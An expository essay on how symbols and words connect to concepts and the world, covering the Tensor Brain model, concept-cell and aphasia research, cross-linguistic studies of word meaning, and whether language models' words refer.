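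The test of familiarity was fairly easy, though, because the "familiar" photos were copies of the training photos that the researchers had rotated, shifted, flipped or otherwise distorted. A model that recognises Sparky in a tilted copy of a training photo might not recognise him in a photo taken on another day, or distinguish him from a lookalike.

The full model was better at identifying relationships, even with new objects. Its first choice of predicate was correct 45.09% of the time, compared with 31.68% for the version that only passed activity upward. For combinations of subject, predicate and object that never occurred in training, its recall score was 81.61% when it received the correct classes of the two objects, compared with 76.05% and 78.79% for two earlier models.

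Another experiment tested whether knowledge of properties that can't be seen can affect perception. Tresp and colleagues labelled all living things "Dangerous" and all non-living things "Harmless". (This rule makes Sparky dangerous, although the article lists him as harmless in its example labels.) The model learned these labels only as part of its *semantic memory*, its store of general knowledge, because Tresp and colleagues left them out of its perception training.

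- From perception alone, the model was right 52.01% of the time, which is about chance for two labels.
- When it consulted semantic memory, it was right 100% of the time.
- When it had learned the labels in semantic memory but used only its ordinary perceptual process, it was right 98.24% of the time. Tresp and colleagues call this *enriched perception*.

In the last result, the model applied the label to what it saw without separately recalling it, because perception and memory use the same embeddings. Learning that an object is dangerous changes the object's embedding, and that embedding is activated when the model sees and identifies the object.

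But in this experiment, "dangerous" was only another name for "living". For familiar objects, a version of the model assigned the broadest classes, such as living being, with 98.20% accuracy, almost the same as the 98.24% for danger. The experiment shows that the model can apply a label from memory when it perceives an object, but not that it understands danger, since nothing in the photographs ever harmed it.

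The model also learned that some relations between concepts hold in only one direction. When the researchers activated Dog, the model gave Mammal a probability of 100%, but when they activated Mammal, it gave Dog only 38%. This lets the model reason by a chain of labels. For example, if a picture gives Mammal a probability of 60% and the model then selects Dog, that probability rises to 100%.

These percentages are supposed to reflect how often one label accompanies another, but the 38% is probably not a real frequency. The model also classes people as mammals, and the data contain 4,987 people, so for that figure to be right, the photographs would have to show more than 3,000 dogs. That seems unlikely in a collection with 100 classes. The difference between the two directions is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number.

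### Who supplies the labels?

The model's link to the world depends partly on people. Human annotators decided which regions of the photographs showed dogs, and the vision network had already learned from another large set of labelled photographs. The researchers also supplied the hierarchy of classes and the rule about danger. So the model learned to match its "Dog" unit to pictures that English speakers call pictures of dogs. The model goes further than Harnad's dictionary, because it can label a new photograph without help. But the model doesn't explain how the first speakers, or an animal without language, came to have a symbol for dogs.

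Tresp and colleagues partly addressed the question by having the model label pictures itself. They trained it on 2,000 photographs with human labels, then had it label another 2,000 and learn from those labels. Its average accuracy on new objects rose from 74.78% to 75.08%. Its memory of the objects people had labelled stayed intact, but it recalled the correct class for only 85.51% of the objects it had labelled itself. The gain in accuracy was small and depended on the model first learning well from human labels.

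Tresp and Li give self-generated labels a larger role in their 2024 review, where no outside agent supplies labels. The brain treats its own guesses as correct and adjusts its embeddings to fit them. When an agent labels something first "Sparky" and then "Dog", this training moves Sparky's embedding towards the visual input and towards whatever makes "Dog" likely to follow. Tresp and Li suggest that the brain could find its first concepts by detecting recurring patterns in its own activity.

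This would make the agent less dependent on teachers, but it would also remove a source of correction. If an agent mistakes the lookalike for Sparky and trains on that label, Sparky's embedding will fit the lookalike better, and the agent will be more likely to repeat the mistake. Tresp and Li acknowledge a similar danger with memory. Recalling an event also generates labels, and if the brain learns from them, it may gradually falsify the memory. They suggest this may explain why people's memories change when they recall them, but they report no new experiments.

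Softmax treats the colours as alternatives, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If Sparky is black and white, the model might give each colour 50%, but it would do the same for a dog that was entirely black in half of its sightings and entirely white in the other half. Tresp and Li suggest two solutions. The model could have a separate label for "black and white", or it could treat "black or not black" and "white or not white" as two independent questions. Interpreting a label's probability therefore requires knowing which other labels the model treats as alternatives to it.

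### Measurement and distributed indices

Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes or Heisenberg*, compare labelling with measurement in quantum physics, where measuring a system changes its state. In the Tensor Brain, selecting "Dog" likewise changes the representation layer. They show that the model's equations approximate a probabilistic version of quantum measurement, and that in a special case this version gives the same results as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. They consider it more plausible that the brain carries out only the probabilistic calculations, and don't claim that it is a quantum computer.

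Their proposals about the index layer matter more for the grounding problem. In the standard model, each symbol has its own unit, and an agent that meets something new assigns an unused unit to it. In the alternative, a symbol is a pattern of activity across several units, each of which is either on or off, so twenty units could represent up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, symbols. A neural network would then compute each symbol's embedding from its pattern. Tresp and colleagues suggest that early sensory activity might serve as the pattern, in which case the brain would need no separate index layer for this purpose. But they add that storing and retrieving such patterns may require a further set of single-unit indices.

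A pattern across twenty units can be as discrete as a single unit, because an agent can use one pattern for Dog and another for Cat, with no patterns in between. Evidence that the brain spreads a concept over many neurons is therefore not evidence against symbols.

### One cell for each concept?

The best evidence for something like an index comes from *concept cells*. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, responded to very different pictures of one person or landmark and hardly at all to other pictures. A few also responded to the person's written name. A photograph and a written name share almost no visual features, so these cells were presumably responding to who the person was.

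Many cells probably respond to each concept, such as a person one knows. If only one cell responded to a given actor, researchers would have a tiny chance of finding it. A cell that responds to one actor might also respond to many other people, because researchers can show a patient only a small number of pictures. Tresp and colleagues report that most researchers favour a *sparse* code, in which a small group of neurons represents each item. Tresp and Li likewise describe an index in the brain as a group of neurons.

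It is also uncertain whether concept cells are needed for understanding. People with severe damage to both hippocampi struggle to form new memories of events but still understand ordinary words. Concept cells may therefore do more to link known people and places to new memories than to store knowledge about them. The Tensor Brain is compatible with this, since in it new indices start in the medial temporal lobe and the brain can later copy them to the cortex.

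Studies of the whole cortex give a different picture. Alexander Huth and colleagues (2016) scanned seven people listening to more than two hours of stories, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen. They then built a statistical model that predicted the response at each point in the cortex from the meanings of the words. Word meanings predicted activity in large areas of both hemispheres, and different areas responded to different groups of related words. The layout of these areas was broadly similar across listeners.

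These maps fit the representation layer well, but they can't rule out an index layer. At each point, the scanner measures the combined effect of a very large number of neurons, so the map wouldn't show one neuron in a hundred thousand that responded only to "dog". Tresp and colleagues note that in their model, one active index excites many representation units, so an observer might see only widespread activity.

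Mohsen Jamali and colleagues (2024) recorded from single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while patients undergoing brain surgery listened to sentences. This method avoids averaging across many neurons. Some neurons responded mainly to words from one broad group, such as words for actions or animals. The responses also depended on the sentence, and they differed between words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son". The researchers could predict a word's group from the combined activity of many neurons.

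These neurons responded to meaning and not just sound, but they were much less selective than an index for Dog would be. They look more like units in the representation layer. More selective cells could still exist, because a study of a few hundred neurons and a limited number of sentences could easily miss them.

### The hub and the spokes

Brain damage gives a different kind of evidence because it can show which areas people need for understanding. In the *hub-and-spoke model*, areas for vision, hearing, movement and other abilities are the spokes, and the anterior (front) temporal lobes are a hub that connects them. The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which these areas waste away. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, whether doctors test them with words, pictures or sounds, but they often remember recent events fairly well.

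Semantic dementia is evidence that information from different senses comes together in a hub. If a concept were only activity spread over the sensory areas, damage to one region shouldn't affect every kind of test. Tresp and colleagues suggest that the brain might keep long-term concept indices in this hub.

Patients' errors are harder to interpret. Patients tend to lose specific and unusual concepts first, so a patient might call a zebra a horse and later call both animals dogs. The Tensor Brain can produce errors of this kind. In the example with three labels, suppose the model has lost its index for Cat and is shown a cat, which gives the units inputs of 2 and −1. Only the labels Dog and Bench remain, and Dog gets a probability of 74%.

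Brain damage tends to remove "zebra" before "horse". If each concept had its own unit, damage should remove the two about equally often. A distributed code explains the order better, because horses share many features with other familiar animals. The remaining neurons can therefore still support a rough concept of a horse after they have lost what distinguishes a zebra. Single-unit indices could also explain the order if the brain kept more copies of the common ones, but this would need separate evidence.

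The findings support a hub and make it very unlikely that the brain uses one neuron per concept. They don't settle whether the hub contains separate patterns that act as symbols or a code in which concepts blend gradually into one another. Tresp and colleagues accept that the boundary between their two layers may be blurred in the brain and cite a proposal that groups of neurons form a continuum from the more sensory to the more abstract.

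### Are concepts made of perceptions?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that concepts are perceptual. In his theory of *perceptual symbol systems*, thinking of a hammer partly re-creates the states of seeing a hammer, hearing it strike and swinging it. On the opposing *amodal* view, concepts have their own format, and the concept of a hammer resembles those experiences no more than the word "hammer" does. Fodor's inner language is the usual example of an amodal system.

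Barsalou's theory has a simple solution to the grounding problem, because symbols made from perceptions need no separate link to perception. Brain imaging gives the theory some support, since reading a verb such as "kick" can activate brain areas involved in movement. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 2008 that this activity might be a side effect. An amodal concept could become active first and then excite the motor areas, just as the smell of food can make someone's mouth water even though saliva is not part of the concept of food.

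Some studies support this objection. After brain damage, some people can no longer use tools but can still name them, so being able to use a hammer can't be essential to recognising one. People blind from birth make much the same fine distinctions as sighted people between verbs such as "glance" and "stare", and they must have learned these distinctions largely through language. These findings count against the strongest form of the embodied view, that nobody could have a concept without the relevant experience. They are compatible with the weaker claim that experience normally contributes to concepts and makes them richer.

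The Tensor Brain combines the two views. Its indices are amodal, since the unit for Hammer doesn't resemble a hammer, but its embeddings link each index to perception. Tresp and Li describe a representation layer with visual, auditory, tactile and abstract parts, so that "Barking" would mainly excite the auditory part. But the experiments used only photographs and written labels, so they can't show whether sounds or movements would ground a concept in the same way.

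Much remains to be explained about how a predicate such as ownedBy could be tied to perception. Tresp and colleagues left the dogs' owners out of all the photographs, so the model could learn about ownership only from the triples it received. Those triples connect ownedBy to Sparky, whose embedding fits his appearance, so the predicate has an indirect link to perception. But ownership, unlike Harnad's zebra, is not a combination of visible features. A person presumably learns what ownership means from promises, quarrels and sales, which have no counterpart in the model's training.

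## Do words match the concepts in a speaker's mind?

Nobody can see that Jack owns the dog Sparky, so a child learning the word "owns" depends heavily on how other people use it. The child must learn to use the word roughly as they do, or the word won't help settle who owns the dog. But the child's concept of ownership may still differ from theirs, because people can use a word in the same way without thinking alike.

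### How a signal gets a public meaning

In the 1969 book *Convention*, David Lewis explained public meaning with a simple game. Suppose a dog, Sparky, is equally likely to be at the gate or in the garden. Jack can see where Sparky is, but Mary can't. Jack rings a bell once or twice, Mary goes to one of the two places, and both want her to find the dog. Jack has four possible rules for ringing, and Mary has four for responding. The table shows how often she finds Sparky under each combination.

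| | Mary: one ring, gate; two rings, garden | Mary: one ring, garden; two rings, gate | Mary: always gate | Mary: always garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack: one ring for gate, two for garden | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Jack: two rings for gate, one for garden | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Jack: always one ring | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Jack: always two rings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only two combinations always succeed, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In one, a single ring means that Sparky is at the gate, and in the other it means that he is in the garden. Jack's rule alone doesn't determine what a ring means, because it always succeeds with one of Mary's rules and always fails with another. Once the two are using a signalling system, neither can do better by changing only their own rule. This makes the system a *convention* in Lewis's sense, meaning that people conform to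 it because they expect others to, and that a different regularity would have worked as well.

Jack and Mary could choose a system by discussing it in English, but the first speakers had no language for such a discussion. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that they didn't need one. If both players repeat more often whatever has worked, and the two places are equally likely, they are mathematically certain to settle into one of the two systems in the long run, with chance deciding which. But if Sparky is at the gate 80% of the time, Mary can find him 80% of the time by always going there, and the players may get stuck in that habit, in which case the bell never acquires a meaning.

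The game depends on both players already being able to tell the gate from the garden. In *Semantics of distinguishing criteria*, Takáč and Šefránek (2012) argue that this ability generally comes before language, since a child can use a word correctly only after learning to recognise what it stands for. In their account, meanings start out private, so a small child may use "dog" for pigeons too. Meanings become shared as agents find out which actions succeed and which fail. An agent can observe only what others do and has to guess what they mean.

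Such feedback can leave differences between speakers' concepts in place. Jack may think of the gate as the place where the postman comes, and Mary may think of it as the way to the road, but the bell works well for both. A convention requires people's concepts to agree only as far as needed to coordinate what they do with a signal.

### Labels, access points and instructions

In Jerry Fodor's theory, people think in a mental language, Mentalese, and most simple words each express one of its symbols. "Dog" expresses the concept DOG, and learning English largely means learning which word goes with which concept. Fodor also held that most of these concepts have no parts. He argued that if KILL were made of CAUSE and DIE, "kill" should be interchangeable with "cause to die". But we can say that an attacker caused a man to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, while it sounds wrong to say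 that the attacker killed him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday.

This view has difficulty with words that have several related meanings, such as "mouth", which English speakers also use for the end of a river. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* describes the universalist view that common concepts such as SUN and WATER exist independently of any language. It adds that speakers extend a limited stock of words to new ideas, and that languages differ considerably in which meanings they group under one word. Even if everyone had the same concepts, the words would not match them one to one. Fodor could treat "mouth" as several words that sound alike, but he would need to do this for a large part of the vocabulary.

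The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds that the meaning of a sentence is a structure in the speaker's mind, and that a word links a sound and some grammar to a piece of that structure. Unlike Fodor, he breaks these pieces into smaller parts. The meanings of "Sparky went to the park" and "the inheritance went to Mary" both contain an element he writes as GO, which represents a change of place in the first and a change of owner in the second. So uses that look quite different can share a concept, and a word may correspond to several concepts in combination. Jackendoff also holds that people talk about the world as they conceive it, which makes it harder to explain how Jack can be wrong about who owns the dog.

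Vyvyan Evans, whom Tresp and colleagues cite on this question, separates the thin, schematic meaning that belongs to a language from the much larger body of knowledge that a word gives access to. "Munich" gives access to what a speaker knows about a stretch of land, an electorate and a football club, and perhaps to personal memories of the city. The rest of the sentence determines which of these matters. In "Munich has elected a new mayor", it is the electorate. On this view, a word never matches a concept exactly, because it only gives access to knowledge that differs from person to person.

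Paul Pietroski compares meanings to instructions. The meaning of "black dog" is an instruction to fetch a concept from the place in memory linked to "black", fetch another from the place linked to "dog", and join them. Several concepts may be stored at one place, which would explain why a word such as "mouth" has several senses. An instruction can be carried out well or badly but is neither true nor false, which is one reason Pietroski denies that sentences have truth conditions. Two people can follow the same instruction and build different thoughts, because they have stored different concepts. As Asoulin points out, internalists such as Pietroski don't deny that words have links to the outside world, but they don't expect those links to explain how people produce and understand language.

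The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that language organises people's experience, so they don't simply find categories in the world and then name them. Hardly anyone now believes that people can think only what their language can express. Gary Lupyan defends a weaker claim, that learning and using a name makes a category more distinct. In an experiment he published with David Rakison and James McClelland in 2007, people learned to distinguish two kinds of imaginary alien, one to approach and one to avoid. Those who also heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster, although the names gave them no extra information about which aliens to approach.

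All these accounts except perhaps Whorf's start with the individual mind. Itkonen, in *An Assessment of (Mentalist) Cognitive Semantics*, considers this a mistake. He mainly criticizes the linguists Ronald Langacker and George Lakoff, who, like Jackendoff, explain meaning by how people conceive of things. Langacker wrote that "The clock is lying on the table" and "The clock is resting on the table" differ in meaning because they express different mental images. Itkonen replies that nobody could tell those two images apart without using the sentences, so the images can't explain the difference. He concludes that meaning consists of shared norms of use, which are recognizable as norms because people can follow or break them. The agent who says "fosters" for "owns" breaks a norm of English even though its concept of ownership is sound.

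Itkonen's argument about what makes a use correct is convincing, but it doesn't explain how a speaker follows the norm, which is the question Pietroski and Jackendoff study. Lewis's game suggests that the two questions are complementary. The bell's meaning depends on a pattern across two people, and each half of that pattern is a disposition in one person's head.

### Can every inner triple be said aloud?

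Tresp and colleagues describe the triples that the Tensor Brain produces as an *inner fast speech*, which a speaker turns into a more elaborate *external slow speech*. They agree with Fodor that thought is structured like language, but not that it works like formal logic. "Our brain is more of a chatterbox," they write. Most triples are never spoken. Learning a foreign language may involve connecting its slow speech to the same fast speech, and some animals may have the fast speech without the slow.

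They also assume that any triple in the mind can be put into words. The experiments could not have disproved this, because people supplied the model's labels, so every general concept in it had an English word from the start. An agent that finds concepts by detecting patterns in its own activity, as Tresp and Li suggest a brain could, might well find some that its language has no word for.

The model's symbols for individuals are a better test, because most of those individuals have no names. One of the triples it recalls is (10830, wears, 3495), where the numbers stand for a particular person and pair of glasses. A speaker can express this to someone who can see the photograph by saying "That person is wearing those glasses." For anyone else, the speaker has to give a description, which may fit several people. So the assumption is plausible if speakers may point and describe, but what they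 express then depends on the situation as well as their words.

Some sentences are hard to turn into triples. Tresp and colleagues represent a tennis match between two players at a certain place as several triples about an extra item, the match. "Mary believes that Jack owns Sparky" would need a similar device, with an extra item for the statement she believes. "If Jack had sold Sparky, Mary would have bought him" would need much more. Slow speech therefore differs from fast speech in its logical forms as well as in nuance and politeness. A bare triple lacks these forms, and the theory doesn't yet explain where they come from.

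The model's order of subject, object and predicate differs from English word order, but it has some indirect support. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2008) asked speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events using only gestures. All four groups mostly put the actor first, then the thing acted on, then the action. This fits the idea that the order of thought differs from the order of speech, though the participants were still trying to communicate, and the order may come from gesturing itself.

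Inner fast speech is also different from the voice that many people hear in their heads. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared people who report a lot of inner speech with those who report very little. The people with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictures rhymed, but about as good at switching between tasks. If people with hardly any inner voice think in triples, they don't do it by silently speaking English sentences.

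### The same objects under different names

Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) tested whether people who name things differently also think of them differently. Speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 ordinary containers shown in pictures. Participants also sorted the containers by physical, functional or overall similarity.

| Language | Number of main names for the 60 containers | Largest groups |
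|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | *jar* (19 objects), *bottle* (16), *container* (15) |
| Spanish | 15 | *frasco* (28) |
| Chinese | 5 | *ping* (40) |

The languages divided the containers along different lines, not just more or less finely. Spanish speakers used seven names for the 16 objects that English speakers called bottles, and *frasco* included some English bottles and some English jars. Yet the three groups sorted the containers by overall similarity in much the same way, with correlations of around 0.9. So people whose languages group objects differently can still see the same resemblances among them.

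This is good evidence against a simple version of Whorf's view. It also counts against the idea that a word is a label for a cluster of similar things, since speakers of different languages grouped the containers in much the same way but named them differently. Malt and colleagues suggested that the history of a language helps explain its names, as when speakers call a new plastic container a bottle because it replaced a glass one. But a sorting task is a coarse measure. People can agree on which containers look alike and still have a separate concept of what counts as a *frasco*, which they use only when they talk.

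Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared many more words by a less direct method. They took 1,010 meanings in 41 languages and used embeddings that a program had learned from each language's Wikipedia, in which words have similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts. To compare an English word with its French translation, they found the English word's nearest neighbours, translated those neighbours into French, and checked whether the similarities followed the same pattern there. The neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French equivalents have similarities to "beau" of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. Over just these three neighbours, the correlation is about 0.16. Thompson and colleagues repeated the calculation from French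 to English and averaged the results:

a = ½ (r_English→French + r_French→English)

Embeddings from two different collections of English text had an average alignment of 0.53, so 0.53 is a more sensible benchmark than 1 for comparing English with other languages.

| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, close relatives, days and seasons | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
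| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Words for things that people can see and touch did not align better than other words. The best-aligned words belong to small, tightly organised systems. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, separate kinship terms like "daughter" and "grandmother", and a community that adopts a way of counting has little freedom over how five relates to ten. But irregular Danish numerals, such as *tres* (60), which comes from "three times twenty", align slightly less well with other languages than regular ones do. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions were among the worst-aligned words.

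Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers live near one another, have more similar cultures or, among Indo-European languages, share more recent ancestors. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation between languages. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity by 92 non-linguistic traits, and its link with alignment remained when they took history and distance into account. An earlier study of which meanings share a word had found no such influence, and its results had seemed to favour universal concepts.

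The method measures how people write about things, which is only a rough guide to how they think about them. Thompson and colleagues compared its scores with people's ratings of how similar the two words in a translation pair are. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs. These correlations show that the measure captures something about meaning, but they are too low for the score of any single word to be reliable. "Feather" may score badly partly because encyclopedias in different languages mention feathers in connection with different things.

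The result about concreteness is also in doubt. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Molly Lewis et al. (2023) used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 speakers of the same languages. They found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They also found that languages agree more on how words relate within a domain, such as animals, than on how the domains relate to one another. The two studies may be compatible. Numbers and dates are abstract but align extremely well, so a list with many of them could hide an advantage for concrete words elsewhere. Both studies found that distance and culture matter.

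### How many concepts of a penguin?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for differences among speakers of the same language, whom comparisons between languages treat as a single group. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln. Participants answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and saw every question twice.

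When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed on only about 50% of the answers, no more than expected by chance.

Marti and colleagues then grouped the participants so that people in the same group gave similar answers. Their statistical model favoured a small number of groups, but added one if the answers fitted much better that way, given how often people contradict themselves. With about 100 participants per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

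To estimate how many groups the whole population contains, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Its basic form is:

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Many one-member groups suggest that there are other groups to which nobody in the sample belongs. If 100 people formed 10 groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of the formula and estimated totals of roughly 5 to 50.

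In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about features instead, such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers produced similar numbers of groups. Nearly everybody agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. Across most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of other people to give the same answer as they did, even when hardly anyone had.

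It is less clear that these groups correspond to different *concepts* of a penguin. One person may compare penguins with chickens because both are birds, and another with whales because both live in the sea. Both people may know all of these facts but weigh them differently when answering an odd question, and both would presumably point to the same animals at the zoo. On Fodor's account, they have one concept and different beliefs about penguins. On a functional-role account that counts every inference, they have different concepts. On Evans's account, they use the same word to draw on different bodies of knowledge. The experiment doesn't settle which description is right, but it does show that the knowledge connected with a common noun varies more than most speakers suppose. This variation may well matter in an argument about politicians, but it will seldom matter in one about penguins.

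### Thinking without language

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson collect evidence that people who lose their language can still think, which suggests that thinking doesn't consist of talking silently in English. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logical puzzles, reason about causes and work out what other people believe. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three such people, who often couldn't tell who did what to whom in a sentence that would still make sense with its subject and object swapped. They could nevertheless calculate both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where order also matters.

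Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Researchers first locate the language areas in each participant, for example by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of invented words. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. The areas respond strongly to written and spoken language but very little to arithmetic, logic problems or music. Fedorenko and colleagues also point to people who speak fluently but reason poorly, so neither ability guarantees the other. In a 2025 preprint, Hope Kean and colleagues studied logical reasoning specifically, using both brain imaging and tests of people with aphasia. The language areas were not active while participants drew inferences, and people with severe aphasia did well on the logic tasks.

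Critics can accept nearly all of this and still give language a larger role. The patients had spoken normally for decades before their brain damage, so their success shows that adults can reason without language but leaves open whether they needed it to learn to reason. Number is the best example. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank, working with Fedorenko, Gibson and Daniel Everett, reported that Pirahã speakers could lay out as many objects as they saw in front of them, but made errors when they had to remember the number. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found similar difficulties with sets larger than three among deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a full language, although they lived in a society that used numbers and money. People probably need some kind of counting system to acquire exact concepts of large numbers,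 but they may still be able to do arithmetic if they later lose the words.

Language also seems to affect some visual judgements as people make them. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007) found that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster if the colours fell on different sides of that boundary, while English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers lost this advantage when they had to silently repeat a string of digits during the task, which suggests that the colour words had been helping them. The effect was small, and they could still tell the blues apart without it.

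The aphasia studies pose little problem for Fodor's theory, because he never claimed that Mentalese was English. They also pose little problem for the Tensor Brain's inner fast speech, provided that the brain doesn't produce its triples in the language areas. The studies do count against identifying concepts with words, and they make a theory like Evans's more attractive. In *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), Colton Casto and colleagues propose that the language areas extract only a shallow meaning from a sentence, and that deeper understanding requires the brain to pass information on to areas for perception, memory and reasoning about other people. This proposal, which so far has partial support, is close to the idea that words are points of access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

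### Which words match best?

A word can match a concept well in one respect and badly in another. "Sparky" refers to the same dog for Jack and for the postman, who may know little about him except that he bites. With names and common animal nouns, people generally agree closely on what the word applies to but much less on what else it brings to mind.

Number words match speakers' concepts best overall, and terms for close relatives and dates probably come next. They align well between languages, and people who know the system can't vary much in what they take "seven" to mean. Evidence from the Pirahã and from Nicaragua suggests that, for larger numbers at least, the match is close because people acquire the concepts by learning the system of words. The close match therefore doesn't support the view that words label concepts everybody already has.

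Names for household objects match concepts poorly in a different way. Speakers of different languages see much the same similarities between containers, but their words group the containers differently. Verbs and prepositions also vary a great deal between languages. Words for politicians match concepts poorly even within one language. The same is probably true of words that involve a judgement, such as "graceful", where people disagree even about clear cases.

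"Owns" is harder to classify because none of these studies tested it. People's ideas of ownership may differ as much as their ideas of seals, particularly about what an owner is entitled to do. People can still use the word consistently, partly because they have what Takáč and Šefránek call an *instrument*, a measure that a group accepts, that anyone in it can consult and that everyone interprets in the same way. Sparky's sale papers are an instrument of this kind. Jack and Mary can use them to settle which of them owns the dog, even if they never agree on what owning a dog means.

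## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Suppose a language model is trained only on text and prints "Munich lies on the Isar". Readers will take this as a claim about a city in Bavaria. The model has had no contact with the city except through text, so it isn't obvious that the word "Munich" in its output refers to the city, or what would make it do so.

A word can refer to something even if whatever printed it understands nothing. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes a page that falls out of a biography and into a broken photocopier, which accidentally copies it. The copier has no thoughts about Shakespeare, but "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Other marks only look like words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example of Hilary Putnam's in which ants crawling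 through sand happen to trace an English sentence. The ants haven't said anything, even if a passer-by reads meaning into the trail.

Whether a language model's words refer to anything matters in practice. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, the biography can't be wrong about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Any falsehood would come from the people who interpret the text.

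An invented name is a harder test than "Munich", because nobody has used it before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to make up an unrelated name for a historical person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Maximilien Robespierre, and think it plausible that the training text never used the name for him, though they didn't check. Much of the description also fits his ally Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. A theory of reference should explain which of the two the name refers to, if either.

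### Learning from text alone

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nothing can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns from patterns in the messages to predict how one islander will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

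The octopus can manage small talk. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply with praise, because similar messages have received praise before. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to and has no useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. On their view, the octopus's earlier praise seemed meaningful only because the islander gave it a meaning.

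The bear example is no longer a good test of competence, because today's chatbots have learned from a vast amount of text, including advice about bears, and would probably give a sensible answer. But the octopus could have done the same if the islanders had often discussed bears. Good advice doesn't prove that the adviser's word "bear" refers to bears, so a chatbot's sensible answer doesn't refute the argument about reference.

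Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning doesn't require reference. They hold that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, and that text can reveal these relations. A model that has learned how "Munich" relates to "Bavaria", "city" and "Isar" would have learned much of what the word means. Their view works best for logical words such as "and".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a word's pattern of use isn't enough to give it meaning, even for a word like "and". An electrical AND gate, which switches on only if both of its inputs are on, follows the same pattern as "and" but doesn't mean anything. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if the things it joins already have meaning.

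Conceptual role also leaves the question about Munich unanswered, because Putnam showed with his permutation argument that relations between words can stay the same while their referents change. The name "Marion Starlight" is a small example. Its role in GPT-4's text is close to that of "Robespierre" but also fairly close to that of "Saint-Just". That role may be enough to give the name a meaning, but not to determine which man it refers to.

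### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

The American philosopher Saul Kripke used a name's history to explain what it refers to. Someone first gives a thing a name, perhaps while pointing at it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, each using it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* that a speaker late in this causal chain can refer to Napoleon while being radically wrong about him.

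Putnam added what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" must refer only to beeches. It does so partly because she relies on experts who can tell the two apart.

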